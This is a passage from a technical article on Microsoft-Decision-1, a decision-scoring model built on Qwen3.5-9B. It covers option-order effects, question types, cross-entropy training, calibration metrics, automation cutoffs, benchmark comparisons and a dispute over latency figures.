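The order of the options can also affect accuracy. With 15 options that Kev-0.8B already had difficulty distinguishing, moving the correct one to the top reduced its accuracy from 62.2% to 42.6%. With 15 random options, the same move reduced it by only three points.

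Shortening the list of answers can improve accuracy considerably if the list still contains the right one. On the 150 customer intentions, Kev-0.8B was right 69.0% of the time with the full list and 95.4% with a curated list of five. The 4-billion-weight version was right 80.0% of the time with the full list. For a company with dozens of support queues, asking first for the department and then for the queue may therefore improve accuracy more than using a larger model, although a mistake about the department rules out the right queue.

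### Which design Microsoft may use

Srivastava describes Microsoft's method only as "single-pass decision scoring", and the company has not published which design it uses. Reading the labels and adding a scoring head both fit the phrase. Whole-answer scoring fits it badly, because of the separate continuation for each option. Developers outside Microsoft have made both of the likelier designs work on the 9-billion-weight Qwen model:

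| Model | Starting model | How it scores the options |
|---|---|---|
| Nimble-9B | Qwen3.5-9B | Logits of one-token answer codes |
| Kev-9B | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | Pointer head |
| decider-2b | Qwen3.5-2B-Base | Logits of option letters |
| this-that-model-1.0 | decider-2b | Final numbers compared with label representations |
| Laya | ModernBERT or mmBERT | Score at a marker for each option |
| Jev | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
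| Microsoft-Decision-1 | Qwen3.5-9B | Not disclosed |

Kim and Qardahji counted two output tokens per call. This is weak evidence that the model still uses its vocabulary to answer, because a service's operator can choose how to count output tokens.

Customers could learn a little more by removing an option and checking whether the probabilities of the others stay in exactly the same proportions. If they always did, the model would be scoring each option separately. A shift would mean the model was processing the list as a whole, but it would not show whether the model uses option letters or a pointer head, since both can work that way.

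Small random variations would make the results of such an experiment less clear. Scoring involves no random choice of words, so identical requests should get identical probabilities. But when Kim and Qardahji ran 942 checks twice, the verdict changed on 17 of them. A common cause in hosted services is that the server handles requests in groups of varying size, which changes how it rounds its sums. The resulting difference can be tiny and still change the verdict if the probability is close to the cutoff.

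### The request and the three question types

The customer sees none of this machinery. A request names the customer's deployment of the model and supplies a state and a set of questions. The state can be plain text or JSON. For the 500 ticket, the request contains:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| State | The text of the ticket |
| Question name | "team" |
| Type | "choice" |
| Instructions | Which team should handle the ticket |
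| Criteria | The three teams, each with a short description of its work |

The criteria at the end are important because they tell the model what each option means. Engineering's description, for example, covers bugs, errors and outages, which the model can connect with the code 500. The reply lists each answer under the name of its question. It also gives the name of the deployed model and the number of tokens used.

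Going by PyTorchKR's comparison of the fields, a request written for Jev needs only a new address, login details and model name to work with Microsoft-Decision-1. The replies may differ, because Jev adds a separate "confidence" value to some answers and Microsoft's documentation does not mention one. Software that relies on this value needs checking.

The name of the yes/no type, "noul", is short for Bernoulli, as Willison explains, after the probability distribution for events with two outcomes. With only two answers the softmax formula simplifies to:

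$$p_{\text{yes}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}})}}$$

The probability of yes is 0.88 if its logit is 2 points higher than the logit for no, and 0.5 if the two are equal. OpenAI's competing service on Azure calls this yes-or-no type "predicate", and Microsoft's *Announcing Decision APIs as actions in Azure Logic Apps* (2026) calls it "Yes/No" for customers who build workflows from ready-made steps.

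The probabilities in a "choice" question add up to 1, so this type of question suits cases where exactly one answer applies. If a ticket reports both a double charge and a server fault, the model has to split its probability between billing and engineering. A developer who wants to know every team concerned can ask a separate yes/no question about each. According to *TypedBench* (2026), Jev accepts up to 255 options in a choice question, more than single letters could label.

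The levels of a "score" question have numbers, starting from 0. The result is the average of these numbers, weighted by the levels' probabilities:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k} k \, p_k$$

Suppose the levels for an incident's severity are cosmetic, minor, major and critical, numbered 0 to 3, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.50 and 0.30. The score is 0 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.15 + 2 × 0.50 + 3 × 0.30, or 2.05. Fractional scores are normal. For example, Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) reports that Jev scored the frustration of a customer with failing payouts at 2.34, between "frustrated" at 2 and "angry" at 3.

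The average can hide how the probability is spread across the levels. The score of 2.05 in this example suggests a major incident, but there is a 30% chance that the incident is critical. A score of exactly 2 could mean that the model gives "major" a probability of 100%, or that it splits the probability evenly between "minor" and "critical". The formula also treats the step from cosmetic to minor as equal to the step from major to critical, which few engineers would accept. Microsoft sensibly recommends using the score to order items and set cutoffs rather than as an absolute grade. The probability of the top level is a better basis for decisions such as whether to wake an engineer at night.

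### Several questions and "cannot tell"

According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, Jev evaluates each question in a request separately against the same state, and extra questions barely affect the response time. Qwen's design would also allow this. The processing of each token depends only on earlier tokens, so if the state comes first, the server can process it once and reuse that work for every question.

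Isolating the questions keeps the wording of one from influencing the answer to another, but it also lets the answers contradict each other. A model could send a ticket to billing and, in the same reply, give a low probability that the ticket concerns a payment. The customer's code has to catch these contradictions, which mean that at least one answer is wrong.

The optional "cannot tell" answer, which Nopanen singles out for praise, can also help with yes/no questions. A probability of 0.5 on such a question may mean that the evidence is balanced or that there is none. A developer can distinguish these cases by asking a choice question with the options "yes", "no" and "cannot tell".

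Research on Jev suggests that the missing option can distort results. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) compared Jev's probabilities with known correct ones and found a pattern consistent with a third answer, "I don't know", that the model could not return. Estimating and adjusting for that answer's hidden share raised the median match on choice questions from 0.771 to 0.978, where 1 is perfect, though the third answer is only inferred from Jev's outputs. Microsoft-Decision-1 may behave differently, but its customers can cheaply run the same questions with and without a "cannot tell" option.

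### What customers give up

Willison considers the lack of explanation a step back towards "black box" systems and worries about hidden bias. When he had Jev judge whether each city in the San Francisco Bay Area was a "good city", wealthy Cupertino scored highest and much poorer East Palo Alto scored lowest, with no reason given for either score.

A chatbot would have offered an explanation, although Willison also notes that it might not be accurate. Losing the explanation still matters, because a written reason can refer to a sentence in the ticket, and a reviewer can check whether that sentence is there. With a decision model, the reviewer has to change the input and see how the probability changes, for instance by removing the code 500 and sending the ticket again.

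The model also cannot work things out in writing. A chatbot comparing an invoice with a contract can write down the agreed price, calculate the difference and use the result in its next step. A scorer has to do all its computation within its 32 layers, however hard the question is. TypeSafe AI advises customers to ask only what a knowledgeable person could judge in a few seconds, and to split anything harder into separate questions and combine the answers with ordinary code. Rafe and Das cite one study in which Jev fell further behind a stronger model when checking a multi-step derivation.

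*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports an exception to this pattern. Jev did better on calculation-heavy questions than on the rest of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, while two open-weight models did not. Further tests did not rule out that Jev had seen the questions and their answers in training, so for now the result is a poor reason to use a decision model for arithmetic.

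The fixed list is a safeguard, but it also limits the model's answers. If the 500 ticket had instead reported a stolen customer database, billing, engineering and support might all be wrong, and the model could not propose the security team. Likewise, a researcher who sorts player feedback into predefined themes won't discover new ones. An option called "other" catches some of these cases, but a person or a generative model still has to read them.

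In a worked example for sales teams, Microsoft (2026) uses the model to choose the next action for each customer account and rate its priority. Ordinary code first removes accounts that the model should not decide about, including a fictional customer who had asked for no contact until 23 October. A later step asks whether the company can offer a rollout that fits a customer's deadline and budget. Choosing an action from a list doesn't answer that question, because the sales representative needs someone or something to write a proposal.

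## How the scorer is trained and whether its probabilities can be trusted

According to PyTorchKR's summary of the model card, Microsoft trained its decision model on synthetic data it made itself and on public datasets that had gone through its own process for open data. It used no customer data.

Another developer could not repeat the work from this description. Microsoft has not disclosed:

- the names of the datasets or the number of examples;
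- how much of the data is synthetic, and which model generated it;
- the loss function, which is the formula for the error that training tries to reduce;
- whether training changed all nine billion weights or only a small added set;
- whether Microsoft corrected the probabilities after training, and on what data.

The source of the synthetic data affects what the probabilities mean. Suppose a larger model wrote the answers and got 5% of them wrong. A decision model trained on those answers learns to predict what the larger model would choose. A probability of 0.99 could then mean a 99% chance of agreeing with the larger model and a lower chance of being right.

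Training without customer data protects privacy, but a bank's or hospital's requests may therefore be quite unlike anything in the training set.

### How training produces a probability

Each training example consists of a situation, a question, a list of answers and the right answer. The software runs the example through the model, turns the logits into probabilities and calculates the loss. It then adjusts the weights slightly to make the loss smaller, and repeats this over the whole dataset. The usual loss for this kind of work is cross-entropy:

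$$L = -\ln p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability that the model gave to the right answer. In the earlier example, the ticket about code 500 got 0.90 for engineering, 0.07 for support and 0.03 for billing. The loss is 0.11 if engineering is right and 3.5 if billing is right.

The size of the adjustment follows from the same formula. For each answer $i$, the loss changes with the logit $z_i$ at the rate

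$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. With engineering right, training pushes its logit up with a strength of 0.10 and pushes the other two down with strengths of 0.07 and 0.03. With billing right, the push upwards has a strength of 0.97. The model therefore learns little from tickets it already handles well and a great deal from confident mistakes.

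Some tickets are truly ambiguous. Suppose that 70% of the tickets with a certain wording belong to engineering and 30% to support, and that nothing in the text separates them. The best the model can do is to give engineering 0.7 every time. Cross-entropy leads it there, and so does another common measure, the Brier score. For a yes/no question the Brier score is

$$B = (p - y)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability of yes and $y$ is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. For a question with more options, the squared differences for all the options are added together. The table gives the average result over many of the ambiguous tickets, treating "engineering" as yes:

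| Probability given to engineering | Average cross-entropy | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.210 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.250 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.294 |

Both measures are lowest at 0.70, the true share. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. Many plausible measures lack it. If training gave a reward in proportion to the probability placed on the right answer, the best policy for these tickets would be to give engineering 1.0. If it counted only correct picks, 0.51 and 0.99 would be equally good.

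Cross-entropy penalizes extreme mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. Giving the right answer a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the cross-entropy, which has no upper limit, whereas the Brier score for a yes/no question never exceeds 1. A dataset with many wrong labels therefore distorts training more under cross-entropy.

Neither rule guarantees good probabilities on new requests. A model with billions of weights can nearly memorise its training examples. Once it gets almost all of them right, it can reduce the loss further only by pushing its probabilities towards 1. It makes more mistakes on new requests, but its probabilities stay just as high. This overconfidence is common in large neural networks.

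### Keeping order and wording out of the answer

The model can also learn patterns in a dataset that have nothing to do with the content. For example, if the right answer is listed first in half of the three-option examples, the model can lower its loss by favouring the first position. Shuffling the options before each use of an example prevents this, because the right answer is then in each position a third of the time.

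Developers can treat wording the same way. In some copies of an example, they can rename "engineering" to "o2", rewrite the descriptions and rephrase the question, while keeping the right answer the same. The model then has to rely on what the descriptions mean. This takes more computing time but no new labels. Microsoft has not disclosed whether it trained the model this way, though it did test the finished model on such changes.

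### What other developers have published

Several makers of open decision models have disclosed more about how they built them. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) surveys these models, which vary in base model and method. Quyet-1.0 adds LoRA weights to Google's Gemma 4 31B. Open-Jev, Cloudflare's Clef and two other projects are fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.8-27B, a newer and larger relative of Microsoft's base model. The maker of decider retrained all the weights of its base model on about 95 datasets.

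The difference between LoRA and full training is mostly one of cost. To a grid of original weights $W$, LoRA adds the product of two thin grids, $B$ and $A$:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A 4,096 by 4,096 grid contains 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, meaning $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, the developer trains about 131,000 numbers instead, less than 1% as many.

The most complete recipe comes from Unsloth, which makes software for training models on modest hardware. Its guide uses the same Qwen3.5 family as Microsoft, and its sample code goes through these steps:

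1. Load Qwen3.5-4B in a compressed form, and attach LoRA weights of rank 16 and a scoring head.
2. Convert the dataset into decisions, each with a situation, questions and right answers, and set some of them aside.
3. Train on the rest twice over, in batches of 32 decisions.
4. Use the decisions set aside in step 2 to adjust the probabilities to the model's actual accuracy.

For its published results, Unsloth combined a dataset called typed-decisions with 12 public sources, including news topics, banking questions, school science questions and attempts to trick a model with hidden instructions. Qwen3.5-2B went from 33% to 78% on typed-decisions after 40 minutes of training on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. On Banking77, which involves sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories, it went from 1% to 58%.

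Those gains look larger than they are. An untrained scoring head can only guess, and random guessing among 77 categories would be right about 1% of the time. The starting figures therefore reflect the untrained head more than a base model that can't interpret the messages. Banking77 was also one of the 12 training sources. Unsloth removed overlapping texts, but the model had still trained on other messages with the same 77 categories. The even smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B reached 74% on the same test, so size wasn't the deciding factor here.

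*Beveridge* (2026), a family of open decision models trained on a single graphics processor, used a harder test. It excluded six entire public classification datasets from training, searched the training data for any run of 13 words or word pieces that also occurred in the tests, and used each test only once. It acknowledges that the training data included related tasks, such as recognising other customers' intentions. Srivastava's statement that Microsoft kept its benchmarks "blind from training" could mean that Microsoft excluded whole datasets or only individual questions. Excluding whole datasets gives much better evidence that a model can handle a new list of categories.

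A developer may not need to train a scorer at all. *Releasing the Inner Jev* reads the probabilities of option letters directly from existing language models and finds them better calibrated than Jev's. Part of Microsoft-Decision-1's calibration may therefore come from Alibaba's model, along with its understanding of language. *StartLux-Decision* (2026), by contrast, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and gets a reward for good ones, to train decision models that deliberate before answering. Deliberating loses some of the speed that customers buy decision models for.

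With these recipes, a small team can turn a Qwen model into a working scorer in an afternoon, but we can't infer from them how Microsoft trained its own. With its budget, Microsoft could have retrained every weight on a far larger dataset, or used much the same recipe as Unsloth and spent its effort on the data.

### Correcting the probabilities after training

The adjustment in Unsloth's last step is usually a temperature, a constant that divides every logit. The developer runs the finished model on labelled examples it was not trained on and picks the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy. This does not change the model's accuracy. A few dozen examples can be enough because there is only one number to find.

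One temperature may not suit every kind of question. For the largest Beveridge model, the developers chose 1.5 for yes/no questions, 1.2 for multiple choice and 1.0, or no correction, for ratings. For another model in the family, the values were 1.0, 1.2 and 1.2. A temperature of 1.5 lowers a yes/no probability of 0.96 to 0.89, enough that many cases would go to a person instead of going through automatically.

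Tests of Jev give an idea of how much correcting the probabilities can help. *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) compared Jev's probabilities with the right answers on Banking77. When Jev gave its choice a probability of 1.0, it was right 97.5% of the time. When it gave 0.6 to 0.7, it was right only 44% of the time. Fitting a single temperature on 50 labelled messages removed a third of the calibration error.

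The gap was larger for search results. *Beyond Ranking* (Lin, 2026) compared Jev's probabilities that texts were relevant to search queries with human assessors' labels. The assessors judged only 66% of the query-text pairs that Jev scored above 0.9 to be relevant. A correction with two adjustable numbers, fitted on 2,257 pairs from a 2019 collection, also removed much of the error on a 2021 collection. It carried over because the task was the same, so it would probably do little for support tickets.

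TypeSafe advertises Jev's probabilities as calibrated, as Microsoft does for its own model. Neither test covers Microsoft-Decision-1, which may do better or worse. But the tests are good evidence that a vendor's model can be well calibrated on average and poorly calibrated on a particular customer's task.

### What a calibration score of 92.2 may mean

In its own comparison, Microsoft gives Microsoft-Decision-1 a calibration score of 92.2, which PyTorchKR reports as third place. The comparison also included Jev, OpenAI's Decisions service and five open-weight models, among them Quyet-1.0-Large, H2O-Lightning-4B and Strands-Decider 2B. Microsoft added Jev after first publishing the announcement. Microsoft-Decision-1 ranked first for accuracy, so at least two less accurate models gave probabilities that matched their own results more closely.

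How Microsoft calculates the score is unclear. The most common measure is the expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts the answers into groups by probability, compares the average probability in each group with the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{share right}_b - \text{average probability}_b\right|$$

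Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ the total. An invented example with 1,000 tickets shows how it works:

| Average probability | Tickets | Right | Share right | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 600 | 540 | 90% | 8 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 140 | 70% | 10 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 110 | 55% | 5 |

The weighted average of the gaps is 0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.8 points. If Microsoft's score is 100 minus this error, which is a natural guess, the model in the table would score 92.2.

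The score is less likely to be 100 minus a Brier score in percent. When a perfectly calibrated model gives its preferred answer to a yes/no question a probability of $m$, its average Brier score is $m(1-m)$. Because $m$ is at least 0.5, this is at least half the error rate, which is $1-m$. Microsoft reports an average accuracy of 83.5%, or an error rate of 16.5%, so a perfectly calibrated model with that accuracy would have a Brier score of at least 0.0825. That would limit the score to about 91.8, and questions with more options would not raise the limit.

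Even with the likelier definition, a customer can learn little from the figure. The model in the table is overconfident by 8 points on the 600 tickets that a company would most like to automate. Another model could have the same score while being perfectly calibrated on those tickets and off by 19.5 points on the other 400.

Errors can also cancel out when results are pooled. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to its answers on equal numbers of billing and security questions. If it is right on 70% of the billing questions and 90% of the security questions, it looks perfectly calibrated overall.

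A model can also be well calibrated without being useful. If 60% of a company's tickets concern billing, a program that gives billing a probability of 0.6 for every ticket is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help sort them. The Brier score measures both calibration and how well a model tells cases apart. After Lin's correction, Jev had a lower Brier score than four older systems, mainly because it was better at separating relevant texts from irrelevant ones.

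### When to act without a person

A company can work out its cutoff from two costs. Suppose that having a person review a case costs $2 and a wrong automatic action costs $40. If the model's choice is right with probability $p$, acting on it costs an average of $40(1-p)$ dollars in mistakes. That is less than $2 only if

$$p > 1 - \frac{2}{40} = 0.95$$

The company therefore automates cases above 0.95 and sends the rest to a human reviewer. This cutoff assumes that the reviewer is always right, and a less reliable reviewer would justify a lower one.

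At a probability of 0.96, the company expects mistakes to cost $1.60 per case, less than the $2 cost of a review. If the model is right only 90% of the time, mistakes cost $4 per case. Over 10,000 cases, the company would then lose $20,000 compared with reviewing everything, instead of saving the $4,000 it expected. It may not notice for months, because nobody looks at the cases it automates.

In Islam's results for Jev, 2.5% of the answers with a probability of 1.0 were wrong. If a mistake cost $40, those errors would cost $1 per case, and automating the answers would still save money. If a mistake cost $200, they would cost $5 per case, and no cutoff would help because Jev cannot give a probability higher than 1.0. Only a correction fitted to the task, or more information in the request, could then identify a group of answers safe enough to automate.

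Husain and Saha (2026) write in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* that they often see developers leave the cutoff at 0.5 without checking whether that suits the task. Microsoft's evaluation tool, which uses Microsoft-Decision-1 to mark other systems' responses as pass or fail, sets the cutoff at 0.75 by default. Kim and Qardahji found that the model caught 78% of bad responses and passed 70% of good ones at that setting. At 0.5, it caught 69% and passed 79%.

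The better cutoff depends on how common bad responses are. With 100 bad and 100 good responses, the stricter cutoff catches nine more bad ones and wrongly fails nine more good ones. With 100 bad and 900 good responses, it still catches nine more bad ones but wrongly fails 81 more good ones. In the second case, the stricter cutoff makes sense only if missing a bad response is at least nine times as bad as failing a good one.

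Kim and Qardahji warn that the probability "isn't the chance that the verdict is right". The verdict was right in 51% of the 241 checks where the probability was within 0.15 of the cutoff, and in 74% of the rest.

The 51% is not as bad as it sounds, because even a perfectly calibrated model would get many of these verdicts wrong. For example, a response with a 0.65 probability of being good fails at a cutoff of 0.75, and that verdict would be right only 35% of the time. If the 241 probabilities had been spread evenly between 0.60 and 0.90, a perfectly calibrated model would have been right about 58% of the time.

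The 74% is harder to reconcile with calibrated probabilities. Outside that band, a response passes only if its probability is above 0.90, so a calibrated model would be right about more than nine in ten of those passes. Its overall accuracy outside the band could be as low as 74% only if many of the failed responses had middling probabilities, such as 0.4 or 0.5. If most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, either the model was overconfident on this task or the labels used to mark it contained mistakes.

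Checking a cutoff on a company's own examples takes more labels than fitting a temperature. Fifty labels at $2 each cost $100. But even if a company checks 200 cases above its cutoff and finds 190 right, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 97%, so the company can't tell whether it has reached a break-even point of 95%. It also has to repeat the check when the model changes. Microsoft lists better calibration among the improvements in Microsoft-Decision-1.1, so a cutoff raised to make up for the old model's overconfidence may be too strict for the new one.

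### Reworded requests and repeated ones

Microsoft also tested the model's stability by altering requests in eight ways, which changed its decision in an average of 1.3% of cases, according to Bao's *速度是GPT-6 Sol的35倍！微软推出高速决策AI模型，36项测试准确率第一*. The decision never changed when Microsoft paraphrased the option descriptions or reordered the options.

This is a strong result, especially for the order of the options, which made a large difference to Kev-0.8B in Li and Chen's tests. But the figure is an average over eight kinds of change, and one kind could have altered decisions much more often than the others. If all eight count equally and two of them never changed a decision, the other six averaged 1.7%, and a single one could have reached 10%. Bao also does not give the number of requests. No changes in 100 requests would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and no changes in 1,000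 with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

The test also counts only changes in the chosen answer. If a paraphrase lowers the probability of billing from 0.97 to 0.93, billing is still the top answer and the test records no change. But a company with a cutoff of 0.95 would automate the original ticket and send the paraphrased one to a person. It would be useful for Microsoft to publish how much the probabilities change under paraphrasing, since they are a selling point of the product.

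When Kim and Qardahji repeated checks on identical requests, 17 verdicts (1.8%) changed. This was higher than the 1.3% for altered requests, but the two tests used different material, and a pass/fail verdict with a cutoff of 0.75 can change even when the top answer stays the same. Chat models were less stable on the same checks. GPT-5.5 changed 33 verdicts, GPT-4.1 changed 43 and GPT-4.1 mini changed 47, though Kim and Qardahji did not rerun newer chat models.

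Agents in Microsoft Discovery, the company's platform for scientific research, use the model to evaluate experimental results. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft found the model's scores to be 46 times more consistent than those of a large language model. Consistency makes experiments easier to compare, but consistent scores can still be wrong.

Customers can also check, without any labels, whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other. If the model gives "the customer wants a refund" a probability of 0.8, it should give "the customer does not want a refund" 0.2. When the two don't add up to 1, at least one of them is wrong. A test of calibration alone can miss this kind of error. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) examines whether a decision model's probabilities obey basic rules like this one.

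### Languages other than English

Microsoft evaluated its model in only about a tenth of the 201 languages and dialects that Alibaba lists for Qwen3.5-9B, and Nopanen warns that calibration may vary in the rest.

Calibration can fail in a new language even when the model still interprets most of the text correctly. Training on mainly English examples determines how far apart the logits are, and a temperature fitted on English answers adjusts the probabilities to match English accuracy. If the model is right 95% of the time in English and 85% in Finnish but its logits are equally far apart in both, its probabilities in Finnish will be about ten points too high. A company with the costs in the earlier example would then lose money by automating cases in Finnish that it could safely automate in English.

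The fact that Microsoft evaluated a language doesn't guarantee good results in it either. The score of 92.2 is a single figure, so good results in English could hide poor ones in a less common language.

A developer with an open model can at least measure the problem and try to fix it. AIML-VU's *Qwen3.5-4B-LT-med*, a medical decision model for Lithuanian and English, combines LoRA weights with a Clef scoring head. Its developers trained it on 20,000 English decisions and published its results on a separate Lithuanian test. If the model does poorly on such a test, they can add Lithuanian examples and retrain it.

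Microsoft's customers cannot retrain its model in this way without its weights, but they can correct the probabilities it returns. For example, a company that serves customers in English and Finnish could collect labelled tickets in both languages and fit a separate temperature for each language. Real Finnish tickets are better for this than translated English ones, because customers use slang, spelling mistakes and local product names that translated tickets would lack.

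## How accurate, fast and cheap the result is

Microsoft compared its model with seven other decision models on 36 public and private benchmarks, with 147,137 questions in total. Microsoft-Decision-1 had the highest average accuracy, 83.5%, compared with 82.3% for Jev 1.13.0, according to PyTorchKR. Microsoft did not use the benchmarks in its own training.

Microsoft's model gets 12 more answers right per thousand questions than Jev, which is about 7% fewer mistakes. With so many questions, the lead is unlikely to be luck, but it could depend on the choice of benchmarks. If each benchmark counts equally, Microsoft's model would have about the same average lead if Jev were one point ahead on 30 of the 36 benchmarks and about 12 points behind on the other six. A customer whose work resembles those 30 would then do better with Jev.

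Microsoft chose the benchmarks itself, and some are private. Other developers are less likely to have trained on the private ones, but outsiders cannot repeat those tests.

### A lower rank on JevBench

On 10 October, the day after its launch, Microsoft-Decision-1 ranked seventh of 14 hosted decision models on JevBench, an independent leaderboard. Its capability score was 70.8, compared with 77.1 for Jev and 73.5 for OpenAI's Decisions. The ranking included only models whose cost and response time stayed within limits based on Jev's.

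The website Benchmark Heaven built JevBench and runs it. Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026) describes the version of 20 September, which had 534 decisions in four groups:

| Group | Decisions | Weight | Jev 1.13.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 | 14% | 100.0% |
| Standard | 96 | 28% | 99.0% |
| Judging answers | 146 | 28% | 94.5% |
| Hard | 220 | 30% | 74.1% |

The weighted average gave Jev an intelligence score of 90.4. Benchmark Heaven then combined intelligence ($I$) with scores for calibration ($C$), speed ($S$) and cost ($K$), each out of 100:

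$$\text{JevBench score} = (I \times C \times S \times K)^{1/4}$$

Jev's other scores were 82.7, 83.3 and 52.0, for an overall score of 75.4. Because the formula multiplies the scores, one low score sharply reduces the overall result. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest intelligence score, 96.8, but came eleventh because its cost score was only 28.5.

In the October ranking, cost and response time seem to have affected only which models could enter, so Microsoft's seventh place probably reflects its answers rather than its price or speed.

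Microsoft's result and JevBench's can both be right, because they average over different questions. In September, Jev got 99% of JevBench's standard decisions right, so a competitor could hardly beat it on those. About four-fifths of the points Jev lost were on hard decisions. If Microsoft's 36 benchmarks contain more ordinary classification than JevBench does, its model could lead slightly on them and still fall behind on JevBench, which gives hard decisions 30% of the weight.

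JevBench is also much smaller. If the October test had about as many questions as the September one, chance alone could shift the gap between two models by roughly five points. The 2.7-point gap to OpenAI's service may therefore be due to chance, while the 6.3-point gap to Jev is probably real.

A model's rank can also depend on what is scored. As of 5 October, according to *Jev와 유사한 오픈소스 결정 모델에 대한 정리* (2026), no open model had beaten Jev on the Jev Decision Index, a Hugging Face ranking of 70 models on 38 benchmarks. On JevBench, which also counted cost and speed, Jev was third with 72.1, behind Cygnet at 73.7 and Winnow-12B at 73.2. Both leaderboards used only English data, so neither measures how well the models work for customers who use Finnish or Korean.

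JevBench is independent, and Benchmark Heaven publishes its scoring rules and some of its tasks, so others can check the method. Microsoft's comparison covers far more questions. Together, they support placing Microsoft-Decision-1 in the same class as Jev, but not claiming that it is generally more accurate.

### Later tests

A Microsoft employee reached a similar result on a practical task. Microsoft's *Hypercharging Work IQ with Decision APIs* (2026), presented as a personal experiment, used decision models to choose how an assistant should look up workplace information. To answer "Who is my manager?", for example, the assistant can read one record directly or pass the question to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches and writes a full answer.

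Jev chose correctly on 131 of 134 questions, and Microsoft's and OpenAI's models on 128 each. On a second set of 102 questions, Microsoft's model got 92 right and Jev 91. These differences of one to three questions are too small to rank the services, which suggests that a company with a similar routing task could choose between them on other grounds, such as price or where the processing takes place.

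Zinner (2026), in *When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)*, gave four models lists of options that lacked the right answer. Microsoft-Decision-1, Perplexity's Decider and two versions of Cloudflare's Clef all chose "none of these" every time, even when the options were reversed or had unfamiliar labels.

A harder version offered two ways to decline, one for a missing answer and one for too little information. All four models recognised insufficient information in all 12 cases. When the information was sufficient but the answer was missing, Microsoft's model and Clef Flash were right all 12 times, Perplexity's model nine times and Clef four times. An agent needs this distinction to know whether to propose other actions or gather more facts. Getting 12 out of 12 right is a good sign, but it is still compatible with a true accuracy of about 78%.

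By November, newer models were in the lead. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models independently, published a new version of its Decision Index on 8 November. Nace AI's Drex Max v1.1 and Fastino Labs' GLiDE v1.2 tied for the highest score among decision models, at 73. Two general language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 (77) and GPT-6 Luna (76), scored higher, both at their maximum settings. Artificial Analysis lists Microsoft among the makers in the index's current charts, so customers can compare its model there.

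For most of the index, a question earns

$$50 \times \left(1 + c - (p - c)^2\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave its chosen answer and $c$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A right answer at 0.9 earns 99.5 points. A wrong answer earns 37.5 at 0.5 but only 9.5 at 0.9, so confident mistakes cost the most. GLiDE did better than Drex Max on the underlying accuracy measures, 60 to 58, but Drex Max finished narrowly ahead once confidence counted.

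When a company acts on several answers about the same case, a difference of one or two percentage points in accuracy between models can matter more than it seems, because small error rates add up quickly. One of the index's tests has 15 questions about each of 1,500 documents, and a model passes a document only if it answers all 15 correctly. Drex Max answered 97% of the questions correctly but passed only 63% of the documents, while Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 99% correctly and passed 92%.

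### What Microsoft's training added

None of these tests separates Microsoft's contribution from Alibaba's. That would require asking plain Qwen3.5-9B the same questions and reading its probabilities for the permitted answers. Microsoft has not published such a comparison, and no outside researcher appears to have made one, although anyone can download the base model.

Other models built on Qwen3.5 give some idea of how much the result can depend on a developer's work rather than the base model alone. In the September JevBench, two systems built from Qwen3.5-4B, SemIf and open-alternative-jev, scored 86 and 76 for intelligence and 73 and 63 for calibration. Nimble-9B, which starts from the same Qwen model as Microsoft-Decision-1, scored 79 for intelligence, below SemIf, which has about half as many weights.

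In the Work IQ experiment, 17 minutes of training on the routing task raised a 421-million-weight model's score from 53 to 110 of the 134 questions, still 18 behind Microsoft-Decision-1. Microsoft has not published a before-and-after test of this kind for Qwen. The Work IQ result is weak evidence of how much a general-purpose scorer improves on its base model, because the routing task is narrow.

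A fair test of Qwen3.5-9B would need to shuffle the answer options and include both the instruction-trained and the pre-trained version, since Microsoft may have started from either. When Benchmark Heaven reversed the order of the options, open-alternative-jev's accuracy on yes/no judging questions fell from 72% to 21%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. If plain Qwen is similarly biased toward one position, testing with a single order could make Microsoft's training look much more or much less valuable than it is.

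### The dispute over speed

Microsoft reports a median latency of 85 milliseconds. It measured this within one cloud region, where requests travel only a short distance.

In the first version of Srivastava's announcement, the runner-up was Quyet-1.0-Large, which took 4.5 times as long as Microsoft-Decision-1, or about 380 milliseconds. The revised version, which Pogorelec reported, replaced it with H2O-Lightning-4B v1.1, which took 2.5 times as long, or about 210 milliseconds, reducing Microsoft's claimed lead.

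The 210 milliseconds may not be a direct measurement. For models on its own servers, Benchmark Heaven doubles the time and adds 150 milliseconds, to approximate a busy service that customers reach over a network. It calls this adjustment "an assumption, not a measurement". H2O-Lightning-4B takes 29 milliseconds on a local machine, which the adjustment would raise to 208. H2O.ai, the model's developer, contests the 150 milliseconds added for the network.

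The objection is reasonable, because Microsoft's own 85 milliseconds includes little travel time. Which model is faster depends on how evenly the adjustments apply:

| Adjustment | Microsoft-Decision-1 | H2O-Lightning-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 ms | 29 ms |
| H2O's time doubled for load | 85 ms | 58 ms |
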